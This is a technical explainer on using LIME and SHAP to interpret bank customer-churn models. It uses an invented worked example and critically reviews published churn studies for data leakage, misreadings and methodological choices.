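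For another borrower, the ten bars together favoured repayment although the model predicted default. The likelier reason is that the bars omit the intercept or that the linear model fits poorly. Hadji Misheva and colleagues suggest that the remaining features outweighed these ten, but the software fits its final linear model only to the ten selected features, so the explanation contains no weights for the others.

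Recoveries also ranked high in several of the charts. These are money the lender collects after writing off a loan, so only a loan that has already gone bad can have any. Using them as a predictor is data leakage, which probably explains much of the models' accuracy of more than 99%. Hadji Misheva and colleagues instead concluded that the explanations were in line with financial logic, which is true in that bad loans do lead to recoveries.

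Explanations can help readers find a model's fault if they are looking for one. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies by the snow in the background, and showed its predictions to 27 graduate students. Before seeing explanations, 12 students mentioned snow as a possible cue and 10 trusted the model. Afterwards, 25 mentioned snow and 3 trusted the model. A manager reading a churn chart should likewise question when the bank recorded each feature.

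### Settings that change the explanation

The person running LIME makes several choices that the finished chart does not display.

| Setting | Default for tables | Effect of changing it |
|---|---|---|
| Ranges per numeric feature | Four (quartiles) | More ranges follow the customer's own value more closely, but fewer copies share each one |
| Number of copies | 5,000 | More copies reduce random variation between runs |
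| Kernel width | 0.75 × √(number of features) | A smaller width concentrates the fit on close copies |
| Features shown | Ten | A smaller number is easier to read but leaves out more of the score |
| Simple model | Ridge regression (least squares with a mild penalty on large coefficients) | Another linear method may shrink or drop different weights |

The number of copies is the easiest setting to choose. Ribeiro and colleagues explained a prediction from a forest of 1,000 trees with 5,000 copies in under three seconds on a laptop, so a bank can use more. The limit of ten features covers all ten in ChurnModelling.csv but would leave out 336 of the 346 in the Royal Bank of Canada model.

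The number of ranges can hide an important feature. Suppose a linear model adds 0.01 to the score for each year of age, and an analyst uses five ranges with average ages of 25, 35, 45, 55 and 65. For a customer in the middle range, the coefficient is 0.01 times the gap between 45 and the average of the other four ranges, which is also 45. The coefficient is therefore zero, and age disappears from the explanation although it may be the model's most important feature. Garreau and von Luxburg showed this cancellation in theory and in simulations. The problem is less severe with the default four ranges, because none sits exactly in the middle, but a short bar is still weak evidence that the model ignores a feature.

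Researchers disagree about the kernel width. *Green LIME* (2025) recommends a small width for strongly non-linear models, but adds that a reasonable value is difficult or impossible to choose when the model's shape is unknown, as it usually is with a black box. Garreau and von Luxburg recommend a large width. In their tests on a wine dataset, some coefficients changed sign as the width varied, so the same feature counted for the prediction at one width and against it at another. At very small widths all the coefficients shrank to zero, probably because the ridge penalty outweighs the data when almost every copy has a negligible weight. The last row of the invented example is therefore a theoretical limit that the standard software would not reach.

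*Regional Explanations* (2026) notes that tuning LIME's kernel width gets harder as the number of features grows. An analyst can at least run LIME at two or three widths and treat a feature's effect as unexplained if its weight changes sign or it drops out of the explanation.

### Copies of customers who could not exist

LIME draws each feature separately, so the copies lose any relationship between features in the real data. In the credit-card file, transactions and spending rise and fall together, but LIME will still produce copies with very many transactions and hardly any spending.

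The black box scores these unrealistic copies like any others. A boosted-tree model sends each one through its splits to some end group, but the training data contained few or no such customers to show whether the score is sensible. The linear fit then gives that score the same weight as a plausible customer's at the same distance. Molnar, König and colleagues (2020) warn in *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* that methods based on altered data can mislead in this way, especially when the model relies on interactions.

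In *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, Burger (2026) measured how unusual LIME's copies are, using US census records and a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees. A detector flagged records that lay unusually far from real ones. It flagged 10.1% of real people it had not seen before and 35.9% of LIME's copies. Burger also made copies by resampling the 150 real people most similar to the one being explained, and the detector flagged 4.2% of those.

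For 90% of the 250 people, the most important feature differed between copies made by LIME's own sampling and copies made by resampling. The linear models fitted with LIME's own sampling also matched the forest's predictions less closely for nearby real people, with an average squared error of 0.017, compared with 0.006 under resampling.

Broken correlations are probably not the main reason for that gap. When Burger shuffled every column of the resampled records, which breaks the relationships but keeps the copies near the person, the top feature changed in 20% of cases. Drawing a new resample without shuffling changed it in 8%. LIME's sampling differs in other ways too, and drawing from the whole population is a likely cause of much of the rest.

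Burger also turned off the division into ranges, which makes the software draw from a bell curve with no limits. About 0.2% of the copies then broke a physical rule, for example by having negative working hours. The problem is much worse for columns that are zero for most people. When Burger added bell-curve noise to five numeric features, including capital gains and losses, 73% of the copies broke a rule, mostly by having a negative gain or loss. A bank would have the same problem with columns for fees or overdraft use. The default ranges avoid it by keeping every number between the lowest and highest values in the training data, but they do not restore the correlations.

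If transactions and spending always move together among real customers, an analyst who resamples those customers can't tell which of the two the model responds to. Artificial combinations help with this, provided the analyst wants to know how the model treats hypothetical records rather than the bank's customers.

### What the local fit statistic reveals

Along with the weights, the software returns a local R² and the linear model's prediction for the customer. R² is the share of the variation in the copies' scores that the linear model reproduces, with close copies counting for more. A value of 1 means the linear model matches the copies' scores exactly, and a value near 0 means it does little better than predicting the average score for every copy.

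A low R² is a good reason to discard an explanation. *Which LIME should I trust?* (Knab, Marton and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the method and its variants, traces poor fidelity both to copies that represent the customer's surroundings badly and to a linear model that is too simple for the black box. More copies would fix neither problem. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025) replaces the straight lines with bent ones and samples closer to the case. At the default width, its errors were lower than LIME's on two public datasets. However, a bent line is harder to chart than a single weight.

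A high R² is less informative. In the invented example, the default fit has an R² of 0.92, but its weight for inactivity is more than a quarter below the 0.30 that this customer's score would lose if the customer were active. R² is also calculated on the same artificial copies that LIME used for the fit, so it can be high even if those copies don't resemble any real customers.

It also averages over the neighbourhood, and most of the neighbourhood lies far from the customer. Burger tested this on an artificial problem with two features, choosing 50 points where a neural network's score was close to 0.5 and fitting a simple model around each one. The average squared error was 0.109 close to the point but 0.054 over the whole neighbourhood, because only 4.3% of the test copies were close. These simple models were logistic regressions, whereas LIME's are linear, and borderline points are probably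 the hardest to explain. But staff are also most likely to question the explanations for customers whose scores fall near the bank's threshold.

A quick extra check is to compare the linear model's prediction for that customer with the black box's score. In Burger's census test the two differed by 0.09 on average under LIME's own sampling, which is enough to move a customer across a threshold. Banks should make both checks for each customer. *An End-to-End Explainable AI Framework with Automated LLM-Based Natural Language Explanation Generation* (2026), a study of energy systems, averages the local R² over all its test cases. This is a fair way to compare models, but a good average can hide a worthless explanation for one customer.

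## How SHAP divides a score among its inputs

LIME's bars for the example customer add up to 0.52, while her score is 0.60. SHAP avoids this mismatch because its feature shares add up to the entire gap between the customer's score and a starting score, usually the average for some group of customers. It divides the gap using a rule from game theory, which Lloyd Shapley worked out in 1953 to split a team's winnings among players whose contributions depend on who else is on the team. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, treated the features as players and the model's output as the winnings, as a few earlier researchers had done, and named the resulting attributions SHAP values.

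### Every order in which features can be revealed

Suppose the starting point is one reference customer who is younger, active and holds several products. The invented model scores him 0.10. An analyst can turn his record into the example customer's by changing one feature at a time, and the score ends at 0.60. The size of each step depends on the order. Changing age first adds 0.15, because the 0.20 interaction term needs inactivity as well. Changing age after inactivity adds 0.35. Shapley's rule averages a feature's step over every possible order, and three features have six:

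| Order of change | Age | Inactivity | One product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age, inactivity, product | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| Age, product, inactivity | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| Product, age, inactivity | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| Inactivity, age, product | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Inactivity, product, age | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Product, inactivity, age | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Average | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.05 |

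The interaction term goes to whichever of age and inactivity changes second. Each comes second in half of the orders, so each gets 0.10 of the 0.20. The three averages add up to 0.50, the difference between 0.10 and 0.60.

The general formula for M features gives the attribution φ of feature i:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

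Here N is the set of all features, S is a set of features already revealed, and v(S) is the score with only those features revealed. The bracket is the change in the score when feature i is revealed next. The fraction in front is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. Grouping the orders this way saves a lot of computation. Ten features have 3,628,800 orders, but each feature has only 512 possible sets S.

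### What singles the rule out

The additivity equation, which Lundberg and Lee call local accuracy, is

$$f(x) = \phi_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{M}\phi_i$$

where f(x) is the customer's score and φ₀ is the starting score. In the example it reads 0.60 = 0.10 + 0.25 + 0.20 + 0.05.

Many other rules satisfy this equation, including one that gives everything to age, but Shapley's is the only one that also has the three properties listed in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* (Aas, Jullum and Løland, 2019). Two features that add the same amount to every set get equal attributions (symmetry). A feature that never adds anything gets zero (the dummy property). When a model is the sum of two others, its attributions are the sums of theirs (linearity).

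Lundberg and Lee reach the same rule through a different property, called consistency. If a model changes so that a feature adds at least as much as before in every situation, the feature's attribution can't fall. Common importance scores lack this property. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (Lundberg, Erion and Lee, 2018) compares a small tree that predicts disease risk from fever and cough with a second tree in which cough counts for more. Cough's "gain", the total improvement in fit from its splits, is lower in the second tree. The Royal Bank of Canada study ranked its features by built-in scores that are typically of this type.

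The same paper tested whether people would split an interaction equally. In the first tree, the average risk was 20, and a patient with both symptoms had a risk of 80. When 34 online participants divided the 60-point difference between the symptoms, an equal split was the most common answer. This gives the rule some support, although two interchangeable symptoms are the easiest case to agree on.

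Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) point out in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* that the uniqueness result is narrower than its users often assume, because it applies only once someone has fixed v(S) for every set of features. A churn model doesn't supply those numbers because it only scores complete records.

### Scoring a record with missing features

A boosted-tree model usually can't give a meaningful score to a record that contains only the customer's age. The calculation above filled the gaps with the reference customer's values. The software most often uses many reference customers, called the background data. It fills the gaps with each one's values in turn, scores all the resulting records and averages the scores.

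*Understanding Shapley value explanation algorithms for trees*, a tutorial by Chen, Lundberg and Lee, shows that the result equals the average of the attributions against each reference customer separately. Suppose 30% of a bank's customers are over 50, half are inactive and half hold one product, and the three features are independent. The average score is then 0.25. The example customer's age gets 0.25 against a younger, active customer, as before, 0.35 against a younger, inactive one, and 0 against anyone over 50, because there is no difference in age to explain. These three groups make up 35%, 35% and 30% of customers, so age gets 0.21 on average. The same calculation gives 0.115 to inactivity and 0.025 to holding one product. The three attributions sum to 0.35, the gap between the average score of 0.25 and the example customer's 0.60.

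| Background data | Starting score | Age | Inactivity | One product | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One younger, active customer with several products | 0.10 | 0.250 | 0.200 | 0.050 | 0.60 |
| All the bank's customers | 0.25 | 0.210 | 0.115 | 0.025 | 0.60 |
| Only the bank's inactive customers | 0.33 | 0.245 | 0 | 0.025 | 0.60 |

The model, the customer and the score are the same in every row. Inactivity's SHAP value falls from 0.20 to 0.115 because half of the bank's customers are inactive, so being inactive does less to set this customer apart. In the last row its value is zero, which could mislead a manager who uses her dormant accounts as the background. Her customer's score would still fall by 0.30 if the account came back into use. None of the rows contains that number, and finding it still requires changing the entry and scoring the record again.

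All three rows add up to 0.60, so a manager can't use additivity to judge whether the background was sensible. The SHAP package's built-in additivity check only catches computing errors. LIME's R² falls when its linear model fits badly, but SHAP has no equivalent warning for a poorly chosen background.

A background of zeros is a particularly poor choice because the attributions can then depend on how the data is coded. Chen, Lundberg and Lee give an example in which being male gets an attribution of 0 if the data codes men as 0 and −10 if it codes them as 1, although the model's predictions are the same. Many churn files code active customers as 1 and inactive ones as 0, so with an all-zero background, inactivity always gets an attribution of 0.

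The size of the background dataset also affects the attributions. The SHAP documentation suggests 100 to 1,000 randomly chosen rows. If 25% of a random 100 customers were over 50 instead of 30%, the attribution for age would be 0.225, and with 35% it would be 0.195. Filom, Miroshnikov and colleagues (2023) note in *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* that the mean squared error typically shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of rows, so halving the typical error takes four times as many rows.

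### KernelSHAP

KernelSHAP works with any model, because it only needs the model's scores. It turns Shapley's average into a regression:

1. Choose a coalition, meaning a set of features that keep the customer's own values.
2. Fill in the other features from each background row, score the hybrid records and average the scores. This gives v(S).
3. Repeat for other coalitions.
4. Fit a linear model to these averages, with one yes/no input per feature for whether it was in the coalition. Force the intercept to equal the starting score and the full sum to equal the customer's score.
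5. Report the coefficients as the SHAP values.

Each coalition gets the weight

$$k(S) = \frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{|S|}\,|S|\,(M-|S|)}$$

where the term in large brackets is the number of coalitions of that size. With ten features, a coalition of one or nine features weighs 70 times as much as a coalition of five. LIME also fits a weighted linear model to scores of altered records, but its kernel favours records close to the customer. KernelSHAP gives equal weight to records that are nearly all customer and nearly all background. Lundberg and Lee proved that only this weighting, with no complexity penalty, makes the regression return Shapley values.

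In the invented example with one reference customer, the fitted linear model gives the exact scores for the reference customer and the example customer. Its score is 0.10 too high for an active customer over 50 and for an inactive younger customer. A linear model cannot match every score when features interact, but KernelSHAP's constraints make it match the score being explained.

The drawback is the amount of computation. Ten features have 1,024 coalitions, so with 100 background rows the model must produce about 102,000 scores to explain one customer's score. For the 346 features in the Royal Bank of Canada model, the number of coalitions has 105 digits. KernelSHAP therefore samples coalitions, which Aas and colleagues describe drawing with probabilities that follow the weights. Sampling makes the values vary between runs. Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019) estimated in *Explainable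 AI for Trees* that reliable model-agnostic values for about 10,700 hospital visits with 333 features would take almost two days of processor time.

### TreeSHAP

TreeSHAP avoids this cost by reading the trees directly. Linearity lets the software explain each tree separately and add up the results. The interventional variant compares the customer with one background row at a time:

1. Start at the top of a tree. If both customers would take the same branch, follow it.
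2. If they would part, follow both branches and note which customer's value leads down each.
3. At each end group, divide its value among the features on which the two parted, using the Shapley weights.
4. Average over the background rows and add up the trees.

Step 3 is quick because, as *Understanding Interventional TreeSHAP* (2022) explains, each path acts as a set of conditions that must all hold. A hybrid record reaches an end group only if the right features come from the customer and the rest from the background row. Leaving out the product feature, the invented model is a tree with four end groups, and the division against the 0.10 reference customer looks like this:

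| End group | Value | Share to age | Share to inactivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 50, inactive | 0.55 | +0.275 | +0.275 |
| Over 50, active | 0.25 | +0.125 | −0.125 |
| Younger, inactive | 0.20 | −0.100 | +0.100 |
| Younger, active | 0.10 | −0.050 | −0.050 |
| Sum | | 0.25 | 0.20 |

The software makes one pass through the tree, without listing any feature orders, and gets a result that is exact for the background it uses. The amount of computation grows with the number of trees, end groups and background rows, but not exponentially with the number of features.

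The path-dependent variant needs no background data. At a split on a missing feature, it follows both branches and weights them by how many training customers went each way, a count that the model already stores. The running time grows with trees × end groups × depth². Lundberg, Erion and Lee explained a prediction from 1,000 trees of depth 10 in 0.08 seconds. *Linear TreeShap* (2022) reduces depth² to depth.

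The trouble with the path-dependent variant is that its answer depends on how a tree happens to arrange its splits. Suppose half of the customers are over 50 and half are inactive, but 80% of the older customers are inactive and only 20% of the younger ones. Two trees can encode the same scores as the table above, one splitting on age first and the other on inactivity first. For an inactive customer over 50, the score is 0.55 and the average is 0.305, and the two trees give different explanations:

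| Method | Age | Inactivity |
|---|---|---|
| Path-dependent, tree splits on age first | 0.1800 | 0.0650 |
| Path-dependent, tree splits on inactivity first | 0.0825 | 0.1625 |
| Interventional, either tree | 0.1350 | 0.1100 |

In the first tree, when activity is missing, the algorithm has already reached the over-50 branch and uses that branch's 80% inactivity rate. When age is missing, it splits customers half and half at the top. The second tree reverses this. Both trees give every customer the same score, but SHAP identifies age as the main reason in one and inactivity in the other. Filom and colleagues, who worked at the US card issuer Discover, showed the same reversal with two trained trees. They also found that path-dependent values do not converge to the interventional values even with very large datasets. A real model has hundreds of trees with varied arrangements, which probably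 evens out some of the effect but is not guaranteed to.

Analysts can easily overlook which variant of TreeSHAP they are using. The 2019 paper describes the path-dependent method as the default. Current versions of the package use the interventional method if the analyst supplies background data and the path-dependent method otherwise. If a churn study reports only that it used TreeSHAP, readers can't tell which of the two methods it used.

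### Why the numbers are often in log-odds

For boosted trees, TreeSHAP divides the sum of the trees' outputs, which is in log-odds, before the model converts it to a probability. Attributions for an XGBoost or LightGBM model are therefore in log-odds by default. Those for a scikit-learn random forest are in probabilities, so the two are not comparable.

If the invented model's scores came from boosted trees, the example customer's 0.60 would be log-odds of 0.41 and the reference customer's 0.10 would be −2.20. The Shapley formula divides the gap of 2.60 into 1.28 for age, 1.01 for inactivity and 0.31 for holding one product. These are easier to understand as multipliers of the odds, which are about 3.6, 2.7 and 1.4. Together, they raise the odds of leaving from 1:9 to 3:2, which is a probability of 0.60.

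The same log-odds attribution can change the probability by different amounts. An attribution of +0.5 raises one customer's churn probability from 0.10 to about 0.15 but another's from 0.50 to 0.62. An attribution shown as "inactivity: 1.01" is a change in log-odds, not 101 percentage points or any other percentage. The starting value is the average log-odds, which for the population above converts to a probability of 0.23, while the average score is 0.25.

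The package can divide probabilities instead, but only with the interventional method and background data. For a manager, that is usually worth the extra computing. For modellers, though, log-odds attributions have the advantage that they barely change when leavers are given extra weight in training, as described in the first section, whereas probability attributions would. The weighting adds roughly the same amount to every customer's log-odds, so it cancels out of the gap between a customer's score and the average.

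### Balance and balance per product

Banks often give models overlapping features. Suppose a dataset includes balance and balance per product, and every customer with a high balance also has a high balance per product. A model that uses only balance scores high-balance customers 0.40 and the others 0.20. Each group is half of the bank's customers, so the average score is 0.30.

For a high-balance customer, the interventional method attributes 0.10 to balance and nothing to balance per product. The conditional method fills in missing features only from customers who share the known values. Everyone who shares this customer's high balance per product also has a high balance, so v(S) is already 0.40 when only balance per product is known. The conditional method therefore attributes 0.05 to each feature, including the one the model ignores. Sarpong and Commey (2026) note in their survey, *Local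 Additive Feature Attribution*, that the two methods agree only when the features are independent.

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) used an example of this kind in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* to argue that the conditional approach is wrong for explaining a model. They reason that the inputs cause the output, so an explanation should track the effect of changing one input while holding the others fixed. "Interventional" here refers to changing a number that goes into the model, so the explanation doesn't show what would happen if the bank changed the customer's circumstances.

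By contrast, Aas and colleagues regard the conditional values as the target, and found that explanations assuming independence can be very inaccurate by that standard, even for a linear model. Their case is stronger when the model uses both features. The interventional method might combine one customer's balance of 120,000 and single product with another's balance per product of 10,000. No customer could have that record, so the model's score for it is no more reliable than its scores for LIME's unrealistic copies.

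Which of two overlapping features a model uses can also depend on chance in training. Next year's model might use balance per product instead and make nearly the same predictions, but the interventional ranking would change even though the customers had not.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that each side is right about a different question, and they tested both. They first trained a logistic regression on Lending Club loans, ranked each applicant's features by SHAP value and reset them one by one to the average. The predicted log-odds of default fell much faster when they followed the interventional ranking. This result was almost guaranteed, because in a linear model a feature's interventional value is exactly the change produced by resetting it to the average.

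In their second test, Chen and colleagues used measurements of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and an artificial drug response that depended on 40 of them. The conditional ranking found more of the 40 than the interventional ranking did. The model was a Lasso, which tends to pick one gene from a correlated group and drop the others, and the conditional method gave some credit to the dropped genes. When they instead used a model that spreads its weights over correlated genes, the interventional method also spread the credit, so changing the model was another way to solve the problem.

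*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) notes that the conditional approach needs a second model of how the features relate, while the interventional approach scores unrealistic records. Sundararajan and Najmi show that if all of a customer's values are unique in the data, the simplest conditional calculation gives every feature the same attribution, because no other customer matches on any feature. In ChurnModelling.csv, estimated salary alone distinguishes almost every customer. Analysts can count similar customers as matches, but the attributions then depend on how similar they have to be. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) proposes a compromise that keeps the interventional calculation close to the real data.

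For a churn score, the interventional approach seems the better default because the manager and the auditor both want to know how this model reached its output. The conditional approach is more useful for finding proxies. If a bank removes age from its model, a large conditional value for age would suggest that other columns act as proxies for it. Chen and colleagues add that a plain correlation analysis can also find such proxies.

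The problem is easier to fix for balance per product, which is balance divided by number of products. The analyst can explain the model in terms of those two columns and recompute the ratio for each hybrid record. This removes the impossible combinations, although the two columns may still be correlated.

### Reading the plots

A waterfall plot shows one customer's attributions. It runs from the average score at the bottom to the customer's score at the top, with one bar per feature and the largest nearest the top. By default, red bars mark features that raise the score and blue bars mark those that lower it. With the whole bank as the baseline, the example customer's plot would rise from 0.25 to 0.275 for having one product, to 0.39 for inactivity and to 0.60 for age.

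Each bar is an average over all orders of adding the inputs, and the plot stacks the bars by size, so the intermediate totals have no meaning of their own. For example, the average score of inactive customers with one product is 0.355, not the intermediate total of 0.39.

A waterfall plot also doesn't show how much of each bar comes from the interaction. Without the 0.20 interaction term, the age bar would be 0.105 instead of 0.21 and the inactivity bar 0.05 instead of 0.115. Lundberg, Erion and Lee proposed SHAP interaction values to separate this effect. Against the 0.10 reference customer, these values give main effects of 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05 and a joint effect of 0.20 for age and inactivity, which exactly match the terms of the invented formula. The package can compute them for tree models, but the amount of computation also grows with the number of features.

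A beeswarm plot, or summary plot, shows many customers at once. Each row is a feature and each dot is a customer. A dot's horizontal position is the SHAP value, and its colour shows whether the customer's value for that feature is high or low. The rows normally run from the largest average absolute SHAP value to the smallest. For the invented bank, that order is age (0.105), inactivity (0.08) and one product (0.025).

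In the age row, the dots would form four clusters:

| Customer | SHAP value for age |
|---|---|
| Over 50, inactive | +0.21 |
| Over 50, active | +0.14 |
| Younger, active | −0.06 |
| Younger, inactive | −0.09 |

The two colours separate cleanly, so being over 50 raises the score. The dots within one colour are spread out because customers with the same age entry get different attributions, which is a sign of an interaction. The plot doesn't show which other feature is involved, so the analyst has to colour the dots by inactivity to find it.

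A long thin tail of dots marks a feature that strongly affects the scores of a few customers, which a bar chart of averages would hide. Neither plot normally shows which background data or TreeSHAP variant was used, so an analyst should put both in the caption, along with the unit.

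## What LIME and SHAP have shown in bank churn studies

Murindanyi and colleagues (2023) used both LIME and SHAP to explain a random forest that predicted churn in retail banking. They trained it on the Berka dataset, anonymised records that a Czech bank released for a data-mining competition in 1999. The forest reached 99% accuracy and 98.5% recall, according to *Decision Tree-Based Customer Churn Prediction in Banking* (Alqadri, Hidayatullah and colleagues, 2026). The Berka tables have no churn column, so researchers have to construct the label from account activity. How much the explanations reveal about customers depends on that label. If it comes from the same months of transactions as the features, the near-perfect results could reflect data leakage.

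Alqadri and colleagues found a similar problem in their own data by ranking the features. They trained a single decision tree with at most five levels on a version of the 10,000-customer file with extra columns, one of which marks customers who had complained. Its ROC-AUC was 0.998, whereas Karim and colleagues' best model reached 0.867 without the complaint column. That column accounted for 99.80% of the tree's built-in feature importance, which Alqadri and colleagues recognised as probable leakage. They still recommend real-time complaint monitoring as the most important early warning of churn. That advice works only if customers complained well before they left, which can't be checked because the file has no dates.

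### Age and activity in the 10,000-customer file

Guliyev and Yerdelen Tatoglu (2021), in *Customer churn analysis in banking sector*, were early users of SHAP for bank churn. They compared several models on what they describe as real banking data, and XGBoost was best at classifying customers who left. Tékouabou, Gherghina and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Explainable Machine Learning for Bank Churn Prediction Using Data Balancing*, listed ten earlier bank churn studies. Four explained their models with importance scores and none used Shapley values, although the list omits Guliyev and Yerdelen Tatoglu.

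Tékouabou and colleagues trained 11 kinds of model on ChurnModelling.csv. They used five-fold cross-validation, which splits the customers into five groups and tests on each in turn after training on the other four. A random forest did best. SHAP ranked age first by a wide margin and credit-card ownership last, with balance also near the top, and the forest's own importance scores were consistent with this ranking. Much of this was already visible in simple charts, which showed that customers aged 45 to 65 left most often, that inactive members left more than active ones, and that German customers left at about twice the rate of French and Spanish ones.

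The performance figures cast some doubt on the data behind the SHAP plot. Tékouabou and colleagues report that adding artificial leavers with SMOTE raised the forest's F1 from 0.58 to 0.86 but left its accuracy at 0.86. If only a fifth of the test customers were leavers, a model with that accuracy could not have an F1 above about 0.75, even if it caught every leaver. The test groups must therefore have contained artificial leavers. The SHAP plot covers the training customers, and if SMOTE also balanced those, about three in four of the leavers in the plot were artificial.

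Ndabarishye and Singh (2026), in *Understanding Customer Churn in Retail Banking through Explainable Predictive Analytics*, used the same file with a more elaborate model, a logistic regression that combines the scores from a random forest, an XGBoost model and a CatBoost model. It reached a recall of 0.902 and a ROC-AUC of 0.8654.

The high recall comes mostly from the threshold. Ndabarishye and Singh set it at 0.0611 so that the model would catch at least 90% of leavers. It flagged 1,068 of the 2,000 test customers, but only 34% of the flagged customers left. A stack without SMOTE, at a threshold of 0.50, had a recall of 0.512 and almost the same ROC-AUC, 0.861.

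Age and number of products were near the top of Ndabarishye and Singh's SHAP ranking, along with features they had built from other columns. One of these combines active membership with credit-card ownership. When explaining one customer's score, they interpret this feature as active credit-card usage lowering the risk of churn. The dataset has no record of card usage, and card ownership came last in Tékouabou and colleagues' ranking, so the effect probably comes from active membership. A manager who accepted the card-usage interpretation might promote card spending for no good reason.

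It is also unclear which model the SHAP plots explain. Ndabarishye and Singh used SHAP's TreeExplainer, which is designed for tree-based models, but their stacked model makes its final prediction with a logistic regression. They may have explained one of the three tree-based models or combined the attributions from all three, and these choices could produce different feature rankings.

They also report that 31.57% of high-balance customers in Germany left, and conclude that financially valuable customers are not necessarily loyal. But Alqadri and colleagues put the churn rate for all German customers at about 32%, so a high balance made no visible difference there.

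### The product paradox

Ndabarishye and Singh's main finding is what they call the "product paradox". Banks commonly assume that each additional product makes a customer less likely to leave, because moving everything elsewhere becomes more trouble. In ChurnModelling.csv, the churn rate is lowest for customers with two products and very high above that:

| Products held | Customers | Churn rate | Leavers (approximate) |
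|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,084 | 27.7% | 1,410 |
| 2 | 4,590 | 7.6% | 350 |
| 3 | 266 | 82.7% | 220 |
| 4 | 60 | 100% | 60 |

Tékouabou and colleagues had already reported the rates for three and four products in 2022, so the pattern was not new.

The averages barely show this pattern, since customers who left held 1.48 products on average and those who stayed held 1.54. A logistic regression with a single weight for the number of products also misses it, because the odds of leaving fall by a factor of nearly five from one product to two and then rise almost sixtyfold from two to three. A tree-based model can capture the pattern by splitting customers at both points.

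A SHAP dependence plot has one dot per customer, with the feature's value on the horizontal axis and its SHAP value on the vertical axis. In Ndabarishye and Singh's plot, holding one product raises the churn score, holding two lowers it strongly, and the SHAP values rise sharply for three or more. The dots for three products are spread out vertically, which Ndabarishye and Singh suggest is due to interactions with age and balance.

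A SHAP explanation of one customer's score doesn't show how churn varies with the number of products. For a customer with one product, it would show that this raises her score, and her manager might conclude that she needs more products. But the churn rate is 7.6% among customers with two products and 82.7% among those with three. LIME has the same limitation. Its default ranges for the number of products in this dataset would be one, two, and more than two, so the bar for a one-product customer compares her with all other customers together.

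Ndabarishye and Singh attribute the jump at three products to friction, meaning that extra products bring administrative complexity, fragmented service and dissatisfaction. No column in the file measures any of these. The same pattern could arise if the bank had pushed unwanted products on customers, or if someone had generated the file with a rule about the number of products.

They also warn that only 326 customers hold three or four products. The small numbers are probably less of a problem than the doubt about whether the data is real. The margin of error on the 82.7% churn rate is about five percentage points either way, and if the true churn rate for four products were 95%, the chance of all 60 customers leaving would be less than 5%. It is harder to believe that a real bank would lose every customer with four products, and nobody has established that this file came from one.

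Even if the effect is real, it concerns few of the customers a bank would want to keep. Customers with three or four products make up about 14% of the leavers, compared with 69% for customers with one product.

### Transactions in the credit-card file

Models trained on the other public file, BankChurners.csv, rely on different features. Peng and colleagues trained an XGBoost model on it and tuned the settings with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly recombines the best settings found so far. Tuning raised the ROC-AUC only from 0.990 to 0.991. The final model caught 452 of the 488 leavers in the test set, with 64 false alarms. The SHAP values for transaction count, the leading feature, were mostly positive below about 60 transactions a year and negative above that.

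More transactions lowered the churn score, but a higher total transaction amount raised it. Peng and colleagues suggest that customers who spend more may be moving to products with higher returns. The model may instead be identifying customers who make a few large payments, because for the same number of transactions, a higher total means larger payments. The plot doesn't show that big spenders leave more often as a group, since they also tend to make many transactions, which lowers their scores.

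Peng and colleagues also explain the score of one customer who stayed, in a waterfall plot that runs from 0.024 to −8.547. They describe the model's output as a probability, but a probability cannot be negative, so these figures must be in log-odds. The starting value of 0.024 is then a churn probability of about 51%, although only 16% of the customers in the file left. This gap probably comes from SMOTEENN, which they used to balance the training data. It adds artificial leavers and then removes customers whose closest neighbours mostly had the other outcome.

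In that plot, the customer's 87 transactions contribute −6.87, which divides the odds of leaving by nearly 1,000. The bar would probably be shorter if the background were the bank's ordinary customers, because most of them stayed, and customers who stay tend to make more transactions.

Peng and colleagues also based a recommendation on a single customer. Income category was among the features that raised the churn score of one customer who left, and they suggest that the bank develop offers for middle-aged customers with low incomes.

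The number of products also relates to churn differently in this file. Customers hold between one and six products, and Peng and colleagues found that those with more products were less likely to leave. For the customer with 87 transactions, holding two products raised the score, whereas in ChurnModelling.csv customers with two products are the least likely to leave. One file records closing a card and the other closing an account, so the results don't strictly contradict each other. Still, the product paradox does not appear in this file, the only other public one where researchers could look for it.

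Li and Yan (2025), in *Prediction of bank credit customers churn based on machine learning*, report that XGBoost reached 97% on accuracy, precision, recall, F1 and ROC-AUC. They almost certainly used the same credit-card file, because their churn drivers include its unusual columns for changes in spending and transactions between the first and fourth quarters. The identical figures are odd, because if 16% of the test customers had left, 97% precision and recall would give an accuracy of about 99%. Li and Yan may have tested on equal numbers of customers who left and customers who stayed, or averaged the measures over both groups.

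One study combined SHAP with a causal inference method, which tries to estimate effects and not just associations. It concluded that the number and amount of transactions, the number of products and the two quarterly changes all affect churn. This conclusion holds only if transactions fell before the customer decided to leave, which no method can establish without dates.

### Explanations by customer segment

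A single ranking of features for all customers can hide differences between groups. *Hybrid black-box classification for customer churn prediction with segmented interpretability analysis* (2024) studies models that divide customers into segments and fit a separate model to each. The paper compares new models of this type with existing ones on 14 churn datasets. It also extends SHAP to explain any segmented model and demonstrates this in a case study.

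In the invented bank's model, the average absolute SHAP value for age is 0.105 across all customers. If an analyst explains active and inactive customers separately, each against their own group's average, the figure is 0.147 for inactive customers and 0.063 for active ones. A manager responsible for dormant accounts would want to know that age matters more than twice as much for inactive customers as for active ones, which the bank-wide average doesn't show.

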